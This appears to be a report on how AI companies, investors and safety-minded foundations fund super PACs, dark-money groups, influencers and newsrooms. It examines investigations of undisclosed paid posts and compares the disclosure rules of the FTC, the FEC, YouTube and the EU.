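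OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about the technology business, in April 2026 and promised to preserve its editorial independence. The promise is as hard to enforce as the one Tarbell makes to *Transformer*. OpenAI also sells products, so a damaging story on the show could drive away customers as well as weaken the company's case in a policy debate.

Some investments in media companies have little to do with influencing opinion. Techstrong TV's *NVIDIA's AI Cloud Revenue Grab, the AI Confidant Survey* reports that Google DeepMind is putting roughly $75 million into the film studio A24 to develop AI filmmaking tools. That is nearly six times what Open Philanthropy reported paying its four online video makers. Under the reported terms, Google doesn't get access to A24's film library, so it can't train its models on it. A24 could face a conflict of interest if it were offered a script about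 a reckless AI laboratory, but nobody has reported that Google gets a say in its films.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the network of super PACs that Andreessen supports, started in August 2025 with $100 million. It told Fortune (2025) that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain global AI superiority. Gage lists gifts of $25 million each from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman. The network wants one federal AI law in place of separate state laws.

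The super PAC network Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, called Think Big, and another for Republicans, called American Mission. Much of their advertising isn't about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another super PAC advertisement called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A network that wants friendly politicians can use whatever argument works in each district, so most of this spending is not closely comparable to funding a documentary or podcast that tries to change how people think about AI.

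Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, appeared a few months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

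Leading the Future then became much more cautious. By 26 October 2026 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of federal records. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost anyway.

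Super PACs must name their donors in federal filings, which is how outsiders know about Andreessen's $25 million. The filings give less detail about where the money goes. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

### Build American AI and Innovation Council Action

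The work of Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI is closer to the Future of Life Institute's media campaigns. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as a nonprofit that runs ads about issues instead of candidates, mainly to promote federal over state regulation. It is a dark-money group, a US political nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors publicly. The super PACs' donors may also fund Build American AI, but the super PACs' filings don't show how much each donor gives it.

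Build American AI also paid lifestyle influencers, according to *WIRED*. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says the campaign encouraged them to promote American AI and to discuss how Chinese progress could endanger Americans' jobs, data privacy and national security. The message about China resembles the AI warnings that foundations pay for, except that the danger comes from a foreign competitor and the implied remedy is to build faster.

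Innovation Council Action, another dark-money group, has promised far more spending than has been documented. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it in March 2026 and planned a $100 million campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Sacks welcomed it. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the White House had been unhappy that Leading the Future supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and that the new group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

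Nearly three months later, reporters at *Transformer* searched state and federal records and the advertising libraries of Meta and Google and found no spending by the group (*What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*). The group had posted a YouTube video, with 15 views, about the achievements of American AI companies. A spokesperson insisted that earlier reports about the group's spending and structure were accurate. The group may have spent money in ways that leave no immediate record, because it doesn't have to disclose its total spending until it files an annual return. *Transformer* gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which is on the other side of this argument, but anyone can repeat its search.

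The group's donors are still unknown. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that deleted pages from the group's website called worries about lost jobs, data centres' energy use and safety "hoaxes". In November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported a Utah filing that names three directors, two of them senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. The filing ties the group closely to an investor's firm, but doesn't show that Sacks or Craft funded the group.

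### The Urban Legend investigation

The most detailed evidence about paid posts comes from Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by Philip Dowdell published on 16 November 2026. Dowdell started with shortened links in posts on X. A reader who clicked on one went first to the link shortener Bit.ly, then briefly to an address at mycreator.studio, and then to the article. The middle address contained a code for the creator and the campaign, which let the intermediary running it count the readers each creator sent, as websites often do themselves.

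Dowdell then presented evidence that Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, ran mycreator.studio. *WIRED* had reported in 2022 that the firm used another domain, exc.to, for its campaigns. By 2021, links from exc.to were passing through mycreator.studio, including those of a creator who had confirmed a contract with the firm. Many mycreator.studio links also led to pages whose addresses included "urban_legend" as the source of the click, and any address that included a different source also included Urban Legend.

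The evidence of payment came from an archived December 2023 copy of Urban Legend's web application, which contained an agreement promising creators fees for "conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One creator who had posted more than a hundred of these links also shared a referral link to the firm's site, inviting followers to become paid influencers.

Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links of this kind, most of them unrelated to AI. Over 80 accounts took part in at least two dozen AI campaigns, counting each promoted web address as one campaign. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the administration was right about China and chips, including Nvidia's sales in China. Most of the posts did not indicate that anyone had paid for them.

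The trail of links is strong evidence that these posts went through Urban Legend's system. It is slightly weaker evidence that a particular creator received money, because the agreement was almost three years old by the end of the campaigns and a post that nobody clicked might have earned nothing. Dowdell therefore writes that the influencers have "likely" been paid, but Udinmwen (2026) states the payment as fact in the headline *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*. TechRadar's summary of the same article puts the campaigns' reach at 14 million followers, but many people probably follow several of the accounts and never saw most of the posts.

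The links are weakest as evidence of who the clients were. For Build American AI, Dowdell cites one post that was labelled as an advertisement and named the group. This is good evidence that the group was the client for that campaign, but not for the others. For Innovation Council Action, he cites campaigns that promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel. The group could have paid for those campaigns, but so could a publisher who wanted more readers.

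The evidence linking Nvidia to the campaigns is mainly that it benefited from them. They promoted its letter on open-weight AI models, an interview with Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, and the sale of its H200 chips to China. One article praising the chip sales appeared without a byline on Upward News, a site that sells "native editorial advertisements". Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours, which suggests that the firm knew it was coming. The timing doesn't identify the customer, who might have been Nvidia, a political group that supports Trump's policy or somebody else with an interest in the sales. Urban Legend declined to comment.

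Three of the promoted articles took a cautionary or pro-safety view of AI. Urban Legend has a wide range of clients who sometimes contradict each other, so a group worried about AI may have hired it too. If so, that group's failure to disclose this to readers would deserve the same criticism as an industry group's.

The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns on the accountability of AI companies and so has its own reasons to want to find industry money behind these posts. It has put the underlying data online, so sceptics can check the links themselves. Its funding is harder to check from its articles. The closing note to an earlier Model Republic investigation, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, names no donors, though it says that The Midas Project takes no position on the bill.

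That investigation, in January 2026, had weaker evidence of payment because it had no tracking links. About a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill on chip exports within two days, in very similar words. Two of them typed "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, an error that people tend to make by copying from a shared text. But Model Republic conceded that the influencers might have passed talking points around without pay.

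A third investigation, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026), describes more than 400 accounts that posed as ordinary users, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. From November 2025, they posted thousands of times in support of Nvidia's position on chip exports. Model Republic traces them to an Israeli influence operation but doesn't identify the client. Nvidia said it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. The accounts are a more obvious case of astroturfing than anything in the Urban Legend campaigns, but the evidence doesn't show that Nvidia paid for them.

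### Grants to newsrooms and payments to creators

OpenAI complained to NBC News about FLI money supporting a Tarbell fellow, but it also funds journalism itself. In 2023 it announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project. That money had gone to 13 of the project's nonprofit newsrooms by the time OpenAI and Microsoft started a $10 million programme with the Lenfest Institute in 2024. Nieman Lab reported that each company contributed $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for its own computing services.

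The cash paid for an AI specialist at each of five local news organisations for two years, with three more organisations to follow. The Seattle Times planned to use AI in selling advertising, and Chicago Public Media wanted it for transcription and translation. OpenAI's half of that programme, the partnership with the American Journalism Project and the $10 million for Lenfest in October 2026 total $20 million in announced commitments. That is about three-quarters of Tarbell's recorded income, but at least $7.5 million of the $20 million is credit for OpenAI's products, which costs OpenAI less than its face value.

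These grants give OpenAI less influence over reporting than Tarbell gets from its fellowships, because OpenAI is paying for engineers and business tools, while Tarbell selects and trains people who write about AI. A grant evidently didn't stop The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of the first five recipients in 2024, from publishing a long article in 2026 about the movement that warns of human extinction from AI.

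But the programme still promotes AI. Lenfest's chief executive, Jim Friedlich, told Nieman Lab that it would help newsrooms to "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions". A newspaper that comes to depend on ChatGPT for its archive or advertising sales may be less inclined to take a hostile view of the technology, and OpenAI may gain a customer when the credits run out.

In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) set out a wider plan. More than 50 newsrooms in the American Journalism Project's portfolio can get access to ChatGPT and credits, and two journalism schools receive more than 400 subscriptions between them. OpenAI also supports a training programme that has served over 165 newsrooms worldwide. It presents this as help for journalism, and many recipients probably find it useful.

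Audiences are more familiar with payments to creators who promote a product. OpenAI is using influencers more to advertise ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* (2026). Google has a multi-year partnership with MrBeast, one of the most popular YouTube creators, to build trust in its Gemini model, as the newsletter *A BILLION NEW VIDEO CREATORS COMING SOON* reports.

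Viewers who see a labelled advertisement for a chatbot know that the company wants to sell it. But creators who hope to renew an advertising contract have a reason to avoid making videos about the chatbot's dangers, just as creators on Future of Life Institute grants have a reason not to dismiss such dangers. Product advertising could therefore reduce the number of critical videos even if creators say nothing about regulation or politics in the advertisements.

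### Comparison with philanthropic funding

| Activity | Money announced or recorded | What the audience can find out | Who controls the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $100 million at launch | Names of donors, in federal filings | The network |
| Build American AI | No public total | The group's name, if a post gives it, but not its donors | The group, through its brief to influencers |
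| Innovation Council Action | $100 million promised | Names of directors, but not donors | The group |
| OpenAI's newsroom programmes | About $20 million, partly in credits | OpenAI's name and the recipients | The newsroom |
| Tarbell Center | About $26 million received | Names of the main donors | The newsroom, after Tarbell has chosen whom to fund |
| FLI's "Protect What's Human" | Up to $8 million planned | FLI's name | FLI |

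AI companies and their investors have far more money available than their opponents, but super PACs on their side spent less on elections. Gage counts $27.9 million in election spending by pro-industry super PACs up to 6 November 2026, against $44.4 million by super PACs that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Both totals come from *Transformer*'s tracker, which draws on federal filings, and exclude spending by dark-money groups. The $44.4 million is 2.7 times the middle estimate of spending on AI risk communication in 2026, which excludes super PACs.

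Disclosure depends more on the type of organisation than on its side. On both sides, super PACs name their donors, while political nonprofits can keep theirs private. Coefficient Giving publishes the vast majority of its grants in more detail than the law requires, and no industry group in the table offers a comparable list. The philanthropic side's weakest practice is probably FLI's vague rule for the creators it pays, though FLI does require them to disclose the support.

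Industry and philanthropic funders also have similar kinds of control over the message. FLI and Leading the Future both write their own advertisements. Newsrooms that take money from OpenAI or Tarbell keep their own editors. An influencer briefed by Build American AI is in roughly the same position as Rational Animations was when it made its video with ControlAI, except that the video thanked ControlAI by name.

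The clearest difference is financial interest. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and Brockman is its president, so lighter regulation could make the network's largest donors richer. Most funders of AI risk media would not profit from the rules they ask for, although some hold AI shares that could lose value under them. Anthropic is an exception because it supports regulation that would also bind its rivals. Johnston (2026) notes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that critics accuse people who warn about AI of helping to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. A financial interest gives readers a reason to check a company's claims, but it doesn't make those claims wrong, and the company may know its technology better than any foundation does.

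### The industry's case

Defenders of the industry's spending say that a few rich donors spent years building a network of research groups, campaigners and media that treats AI as a threat, and that companies would lose the argument by default if they did not respond. In *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall, Curtis (2026) makes a partisan version of this argument, alleging that apparently right-wing opposition to AI has hidden left-wing support.

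Parts of this account are well documented. Open Philanthropy was paying video makers in 2021, almost four years before Leading the Future existed, and it later became Tarbell's main funder. Johnston, a critic of the industry who writes for Model Republic, agrees that many well-funded groups are trying hard to bring AI risk to the public's attention. By October 2026, Leading the Future had reported a quarter without new donations, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the safety side's super PACs as a major funding force.

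The order was different in elections, where Leading the Future came first and Public First set out to counter it. FLI also calls its 2026 advertising a response to the industry's political spending. Each side can therefore truthfully say that the other spent first, either on videos or on elections.

The reply must also be judged by whether its audience is told about the funding. An investor who thinks that fear of AI will lead to deaths has as good a reason as any foundation to pay for a podcast, and Andreessen argues for his views under his own name. A rival campaign explains why someone would pay to promote chip sales to China, but not why dozens of influencers would fail to tell their followers about the payment.

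## What funded outlets and creators disclose

In the United States, influencers have to tell followers when they are paid to praise a product, but usually not when they are paid to praise a policy on AI. Most of the people who posted through Urban Legend's links may therefore have broken no federal disclosure rule. A video maker who takes a foundation's money to warn about AI and never mentions it probably hasn't broken one either.

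### Rules for paid endorsements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, requires people who endorse a product to disclose a "material connection" with its seller. A connection is material if it might affect how much weight people give to the endorsement. Examples include cash, free products, friendships, family ties and the chance of winning a prize. The endorser must disclose the connection when a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about it or expect it (FTC, 2025).

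Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a film star in a television commercial doesn't have to disclose a $1 million fee, because viewers expect companies to pay stars. But a tennis player who praises an eye clinic on a talk show has to mention a contract with the clinic during the interview, not just in the closing credits. Online disclosures must be unavoidable, so a creator doesn't meet the standard if readers can see the endorsement but have to click "more" to see the disclosure.

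In an FTC example that closely resembles philanthropic funding, a drug company chooses the subject of a study and pays much of its cost, while an outside organisation designs and runs it. If the company cites the findings in an advertisement, it must disclose that it funded the study, even though it didn't control the research. By the same reasoning, an editorial firewall would not excuse an outlet from naming the foundation that funds it.

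In another example, a reviewer discloses getting a 99-cent app for free but not the $50 that the developer also paid. The FTC considers this inadequate because people would assume the app was the only payment. The video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI raises a similar problem. Viewers who hear the narrator thank ControlAI would probably assume that it gave money, without realizing that its chief executive helped adapt the script.

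These are only analogies, because the FTC's test concerns ties to "the seller of the advertised product". Coefficient Giving isn't selling anything when it pays for a video about AI, and the FTC says its jurisdiction "is limited to commercial speech". *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) confirms that the FTC's guidance for influencers doesn't apply to political partnerships. The test therefore covers creators paid by OpenAI to promote ChatGPT, but probably not those paid by ControlAI or Build American AI to promote a view about AI policy.

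A disclosure test written for products would also give audiences less information about a grant, because a foundation's name means little to viewers who don't know what it wants. Viewers who learn that a toothpaste company paid for a video know what the company wants from them. A foundation might want them to change careers, call a politician or understand the subject better, and it might have picked the channel because the presenter already agreed with it.

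### The gap in election law

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires many political advertisements to name who paid for them, but it has exempted most paid influencers. A campaign that pays Instagram to show a creator's post to more people must include a disclaimer, as Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported. If the campaign instead pays the creator to write the post and publish it on their own account, no disclaimer is required, although the campaign must still report its spending to the FEC.

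The Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) traces the exemption to 2006, when the FEC decided not to make bloggers disclose payments from campaigns. One reason was that the campaigns would report the payments themselves. But campaigns now usually pay an agency, which pays the influencers. In 2024 the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one influencer marketing firm, and the public can't tell from that report which posts the money bought.

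Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's Republican chair, defended the exemption in The Nightly's *The new dark money*. He argued that the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech, and that regulating influencers could lead the agency to micromanage campaigns. This is a serious objection to rules about what influencers may say, but a weaker one to requiring them to name who paid, as television advertisements for candidates already do.

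Closing the gap would do little for audiences of AI risk media, because most of these videos and articles don't support or oppose a candidate. AlterNet's *It's a racket* also quotes *New York Times* reporting that much of the money for political creators comes from nonprofit advocacy groups that don't have to report their spending. Some states have gone further than the federal government. California requires influencers to disclose paid political posts, according to The Daily Wire's *Your Favorite Internet Personalities May Be Bought And Paid For By Politicians*. But the state's regulator closed its investigation into undisclosed posts by influencers paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor without issuing fines.

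### Platform labels and European law

YouTube requires more disclosure than US law does. Creators have to select a "paid promotion" button for any video with a sponsorship, endorsement or other commercial relationship, according to YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*. Viewers then see a label for the first ten seconds of the video. The label links to a general explanation of branded content, so viewers have to look elsewhere for the payer's name.

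In September 2026 YouTube rewrote its disclosure policy and announced that it would start detecting undeclared deals automatically, as PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose* reports. The new wording covers content "influenced by a brand partner in exchange for something of value". ControlAI's sponsorships probably count. A foundation's two-year grant for animation costs is harder to classify, because a foundation is not obviously a brand partner and the money may not be tied to any particular video. Software would also struggle to detect such a grant, because sponsored videos usually show the product but a grant-funded video may contain no trace of the funder.

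Since October 2025, European Union Regulation 2024/900 has applied to paid promotion designed to influence elections, legislation or regulation. This could include a sponsored video urging viewers to demand a law on AI. YouTube requires creators to declare such videos and then makes them unavailable in the EU, so a creator may keep EU viewers by not declaring the sponsorship.

TikTok gives American creators a similar reason to hide payments, because it bans paid political content. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, studied political influencers in a 2025 report, which CADE summarises in *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging*. The report found that some creators disclose payments in a hashtag or caption but avoid the platforms' own labels, which can trigger automatic enforcement against political advertising. A researcher who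 counts only labelled posts will therefore miss some that disclose a payment.

The table shows how these rules apply to three kinds of payment. Entries marked "probably" or "unclear" are cases that the wording of the rules doesn't settle.

| Payment | US endorsement rules | YouTube's label | EU political advertising rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company pays a creator to promote its chatbot | Apply | Required | Don't apply |
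| A campaign group sponsors a video calling for AI regulation | Probably don't apply | Probably required | Probably apply |
| A foundation gives a channel general support for two years | Probably don't apply | Unclear | Unclear |

### Donor lists in journalism

Journalism codes deal with grants more directly. The Institute for Nonprofit News checks its members for financial transparency and editorial independence, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Proof News, which follows the institute's standard, publishes its funders and its independence policy on the same page, *Donors*. Poynter, a US journalism institute, names the sources of contributions of $50,000 or more. Under that rule, the Tarbell Center would have to name the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which gave it $150,000, but not the individuals who together gave $28,650 through Manifund.

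Donor lists are also useful to a newsroom's own staff. Jessica Huseman, the editorial director of the nonprofit newsroom Votebeat, told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters puzzled by an out-of-character article could check whether someone with an interest in it had just given a large sum. Sharene Azmi of the Institute for Nonprofit News thinks people worry too much about donors, and points out that they used to worry the same way about advertisers. But a donor's name may be several clicks away from an article, unlike an advertisement beside it.

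These codes work best when an outlet lists its own donors. A newsroom with a Tarbell fellow may have received nothing directly from Coefficient Giving, so its donor list could be complete without including Coefficient Giving. Tarbell can name its donors on its own site, but a Bloomberg reader has no reason to look there unless Bloomberg mentions Tarbell.

### What audiences can find out

Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish most of their grants, which helps people who already suspect a connection. But someone watching a cartoon about AI is unlikely to search a grants database. A viewer who did would find a grant to the channel but often couldn't tell which videos it had paid for.

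Five cases from both sides of the argument show how much the practice varies.

| Work | Where the audience could find the funder's name |
|---|---|
| Rational Animations' video with ControlAI | In the narration, at the end |
| NBC News's article on OpenAI's legal demands | In the article, after OpenAI complained |
| A Build American AI post labelled as an advertisement | In the post |
| *Transformer* | On its website |
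| Most posts with Urban Legend links | Nowhere |

Three of the five cases named a funder in the work itself, one on a website and one nowhere. These cases can't establish how common each practice is, because the sample is tiny and excludes every video whose funding was neither disclosed nor discovered. The count also covers only whether the audience could find a funder's name, not whether they could learn who funds Build American AI or what ControlAI contributed to the script. Transformer's funding statement is the fullest disclosure of the five, though subscribers who read only the emails might never see it.

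The FTC's disclosure test makes no exception for sincere opinions, though some paid creators think they needn't disclose a payment if they already hold the opinion. Michael Mezzatesta, who posts about climate change, told *The Washington Post* that he sometimes discloses payments from political groups, depending on how likely he would have been to make the post without them. Another creator told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) that he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. Many people who make videos about AI risk could truthfully say the same, but their audience can't check what they would have posted for free, and the payment may have determined how often they posted or which danger they covered.

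### The NBC News case

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on the AI safety nonprofit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI was in a legal battle with Elon Musk and wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it had been in contact with him. Calvin described the experience in October in a widely shared post on X, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. He said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this and said the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence for the dispute with Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

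The Tarbell fellow's article, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), appeared on 15 October. It reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they called overly broad and saw as intimidation. FLI was among the organisations in the story.

After OpenAI complained privately about these ties, NBC added a note disclosing that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and received some of its funding from FLI, according to the Washington Examiner.

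Tani reported that OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself, though the company declined to comment to him. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, found it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the journalism instead of addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

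OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection, because few would have guessed that an organisation with a grievance against OpenAI had given money to the body that paid the reporter. Crosson was also right that pointing out the connection didn't identify any error in the article. NBC's note didn't show that FLI had suggested the story, seen a draft or even known that a fellow was working on it.

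Other evidence supports the main facts. Krietzberg had written about the Encode subpoenas in Puck the day before, and Kwon defended OpenAI's subpoenas without denying that it had sent them. The two sides disagreed about OpenAI's motive. FLI is an interested party on that question, but it would be one anyway because it was one of the groups making the accusation.

The note was vague about scale, since "partially funded" could mean almost any share and FLI's was tiny. NBC had a good reason to mention FLI first, because FLI was in the story, but readers would have learned more about Tarbell's general outlook from the name of its largest donor, Coefficient Giving.

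NBC also disclosed the connection only after the subject of the story complained, which was too late for the article's first readers and made an ordinary disclosure look like an admission. A standard line under every fellow's articles would have avoided this with almost no effort. Fox News's criticism of newsrooms in August 2026 suggests that some still hadn't adopted one.

### Disclosure outside AI

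In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether political influencers would hide a payment. It invented a consultancy called R&H Strategies and emailed 60 influencers, offering $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate. It tailored each offer to the influencer's politics and asked them not to tell viewers about the money.

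Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) describes how influencers responded to offers of undisclosed payment for political ads. Twenty-one expressed interest without objecting to the secrecy, five refused, and two asked questions about it. One of the two, Heather Overstreet, a conservative creator in Missouri, told the supposed consultants making the offer that they were "technically not allowed to do that" and later posted a recording of the call.

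The title of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates the result by saying that 35 per cent of the influencers "agree" to the deal. In nine of NewsGuard's 12 follow-up calls, the influencer or a representative confirmed that they would conceal the payment, which is 15 per cent of the 60 influencers. Three of the nine were talent managers speaking for clients, and one manager later denied having accepted anything. On the other hand, the 21 who showed interest were three-quarters of the 28 people whose responses Tech Times UK describes. NewsGuard ended the test before anyone made a video or received any money.

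The test shows that a payer who wants secrecy can probably find creators who will agree to it. It is less informative about creators whose funder asks for openness, as FLI does in its Digital Media Accelerator. Disclosure can depend as much on the funder's terms as on the creator's honesty. For example, the Campaign Legal Center's petition cites *WIRED*'s report that Chorus, a liberal nonprofit, offered Democratic influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that barred them from revealing the relationship.

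Secret payments have also reached the debate about AI regulation. In *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) identified more than 100 people a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One posed as a struggling young man near Dallas but later admitted he didn't live in Texas. Similar campaigns paid ordinary people to call for tighter regulation of AI. That weakens any claim that only the AI industry's supporters use such methods, but it doesn't connect the posts to any of the foundations that fund AI risk media.

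CDT's researchers found that marketing firms, talent agencies and matching services handle much of the business between political groups and creators. This explains why payments are hard to trace, but it doesn't give a disclosure rate to compare with AI risk media. Research by Britain's advertising regulator found that about 57 per cent of influencer advertising met disclosure rules, according to PPC Land. For paid political content, Integrity Institute's *Defining Online Paid Content* cites a 2023 study by Democracy Reporting International, which suggested that as little as 30 to 35 per cent had proper disclosure. Britain's rules are clear, yet about two in five influencer advertisements break them, so foundations can't assume that creators will disclose a grant just because the agreement requires it.

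### Does disclosure change how people respond?

A creator might keep quiet about a grant for fear of losing viewers' trust. Smith's *Influencer Dynamics* offers some evidence from product advertising. Sponsored Instagram posts received about 30 per cent fewer likes than comparable unsponsored posts. Smith thought part of the difference might come from the effort influencers put into each kind of post. After he adjusted for this using 9,697 pairs of cross-posted items with matching text, the difference fell to about 19 per cent.

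The study was not an experiment, so its results may reflect followers' dislike of the advertising itself more than of the label. Smith identified sponsored posts by looking for words such as "#ad", so any secretly sponsored posts would have counted as unsponsored. Likes are also a poor measure of trust, since a viewer who learns that a foundation paid for a video about AI might enjoy it less but still believe it.

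In a July 2026 survey by the Rainey Center, reported by Linzer and colleagues, 48 per cent of respondents said campaigns should not be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even if they disclosed the payments. Another 18 per cent would allow it, and 17 per cent would allow it for some types of content. The question was about candidates, and people may object less to a grant-funded science channel.

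A foundation could test fairly cheaply how disclosure affects viewers of the videos it funds. It could randomly assign viewers to see the same video with no disclosure, with only the funder's name, or with a fuller statement that included the funder's aims and its role in the script. Afterwards it could ask them what they believed about AI, how far they trusted the presenter and who they thought had paid for the video. If viewers who saw only the name trusted the presenter less than those who saw no disclosure, but still couldn't explain what the funder wanted, the short label would have made viewers somewhat less trusting without helping them judge the video.

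### What a sufficient disclosure contains

The FTC asks for enough detail about a connection to let people judge its importance, but not for complete details. For a funded video or article, that means naming the funder and, if the funder is an intermediary, its main donor. It also means saying what the funder campaigns for, whether the funder appears in the story, roughly how much of the cost it covered and what part it had in the work. The disclosure should be in the work itself, near the start, because people may share a clip or leave before the end.

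A presenter could disclose a funder's payment and its role in a video in about 15 seconds, as in this invented example: "The Larkfield Foundation, which campaigns for limits on AI development, paid $30,000 for this video, about half its cost. It suggested the subject and commented on a draft of the script, but we decided what to say."

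## Whether grants change what is said

Viewers can know who paid for a video without knowing whether the money changed it. A grant could affect what the public hears in five ways. The funder might tell the grantee what to say, choose grantees who already agree with it, or pay for some subjects and not others. The grantee might hold back criticism for fear of losing the grant. Or the grant might keep open an outlet that would otherwise have closed, so people keep hearing its opinions.

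An editorial firewall can stop instructions but does much less about the rest.

| How money could matter | What would reveal it | Would a firewall stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Emails, drafts with the funder's edits, testimony from staff | Yes, if people keep to it |
| Choosing people who already agree | The views of successful and rejected applicants before the decision | No |
| Steering topics | A change in the subjects an outlet covers after a grant | No, because funders can still pay for a subject |
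| Self-censorship | Stories that editors drop or soften while a renewal is pending | Only partly, because editors can guess what a funder wants |
| Survival | What happens to similar outlets that don't get grants | No |

### Instructions from funders

Foundations seem rarely to tell the newsrooms they fund what to say. *Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 129 US funders of journalism, along with nonprofit and for-profit newsrooms. In the survey, 92 per cent of the nonprofit newsrooms and 83 per cent of the for-profit ones said funders had never seen the work they paid for before it was published. About seven in ten newsrooms said they never changed anything because of a funder's comments.

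The funders' answers were less reassuring, since only about two-thirds said they never saw content in advance. Both sets of answers could be true. A foundation that has read one draft from one of its 20 grantees can't answer "never", but the other 19 grantees can. Newsrooms also have more reason than funders to be embarrassed about sharing drafts.

Most funders who stay out of editorial decisions do so by custom, because 64 per cent had no written rules on the matter. Fifty-seven per cent had paid for news in areas where they were also trying to change policy or public behaviour. Preston and colleagues think the risk is greater when reporting covers a single topic on which the funder also campaigns, or when the newsroom has few other sources of income. *Transformer* fits much of that description, although its rules on independence are more explicit than most. Organisations that fund journalism,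 including the MacArthur Foundation and the Lenfest Institute, paid for the survey, which relied on self-reported answers.

Funders also have a selfish reason not to interfere. Tom Rosenstiel, who worked on the survey, told infonews.ca that if a foundation pays for a news organisation and "nobody believes what the news organization reports, what's the point?" Foundation staff make the same argument in *Foundation funding and the boundaries of journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019). One said the main thing they checked before funding an outlet was how much its audience trusted it.

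In 2017, Scott and colleagues carried out 74 interviews about nonprofit international news, ten with foundations, nine with intermediaries that pass on foundations' money, and 55 with people at 13 news outlets. They found that the foundations generally didn't try to influence content directly. But the researchers also cite earlier work by Schiffrin on donor-funded media in poorer countries, where grantees described donors phoning to suggest a story or criticise one that had already appeared.

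### Steering topics and working habits

The foundations in these interviews rarely advertised for proposals. Their staff met editors at conferences, and the two sides talked until they found what many of them called "areas of alignment". An officer at the Gates Foundation said this sometimes took a year and had once taken almost three.

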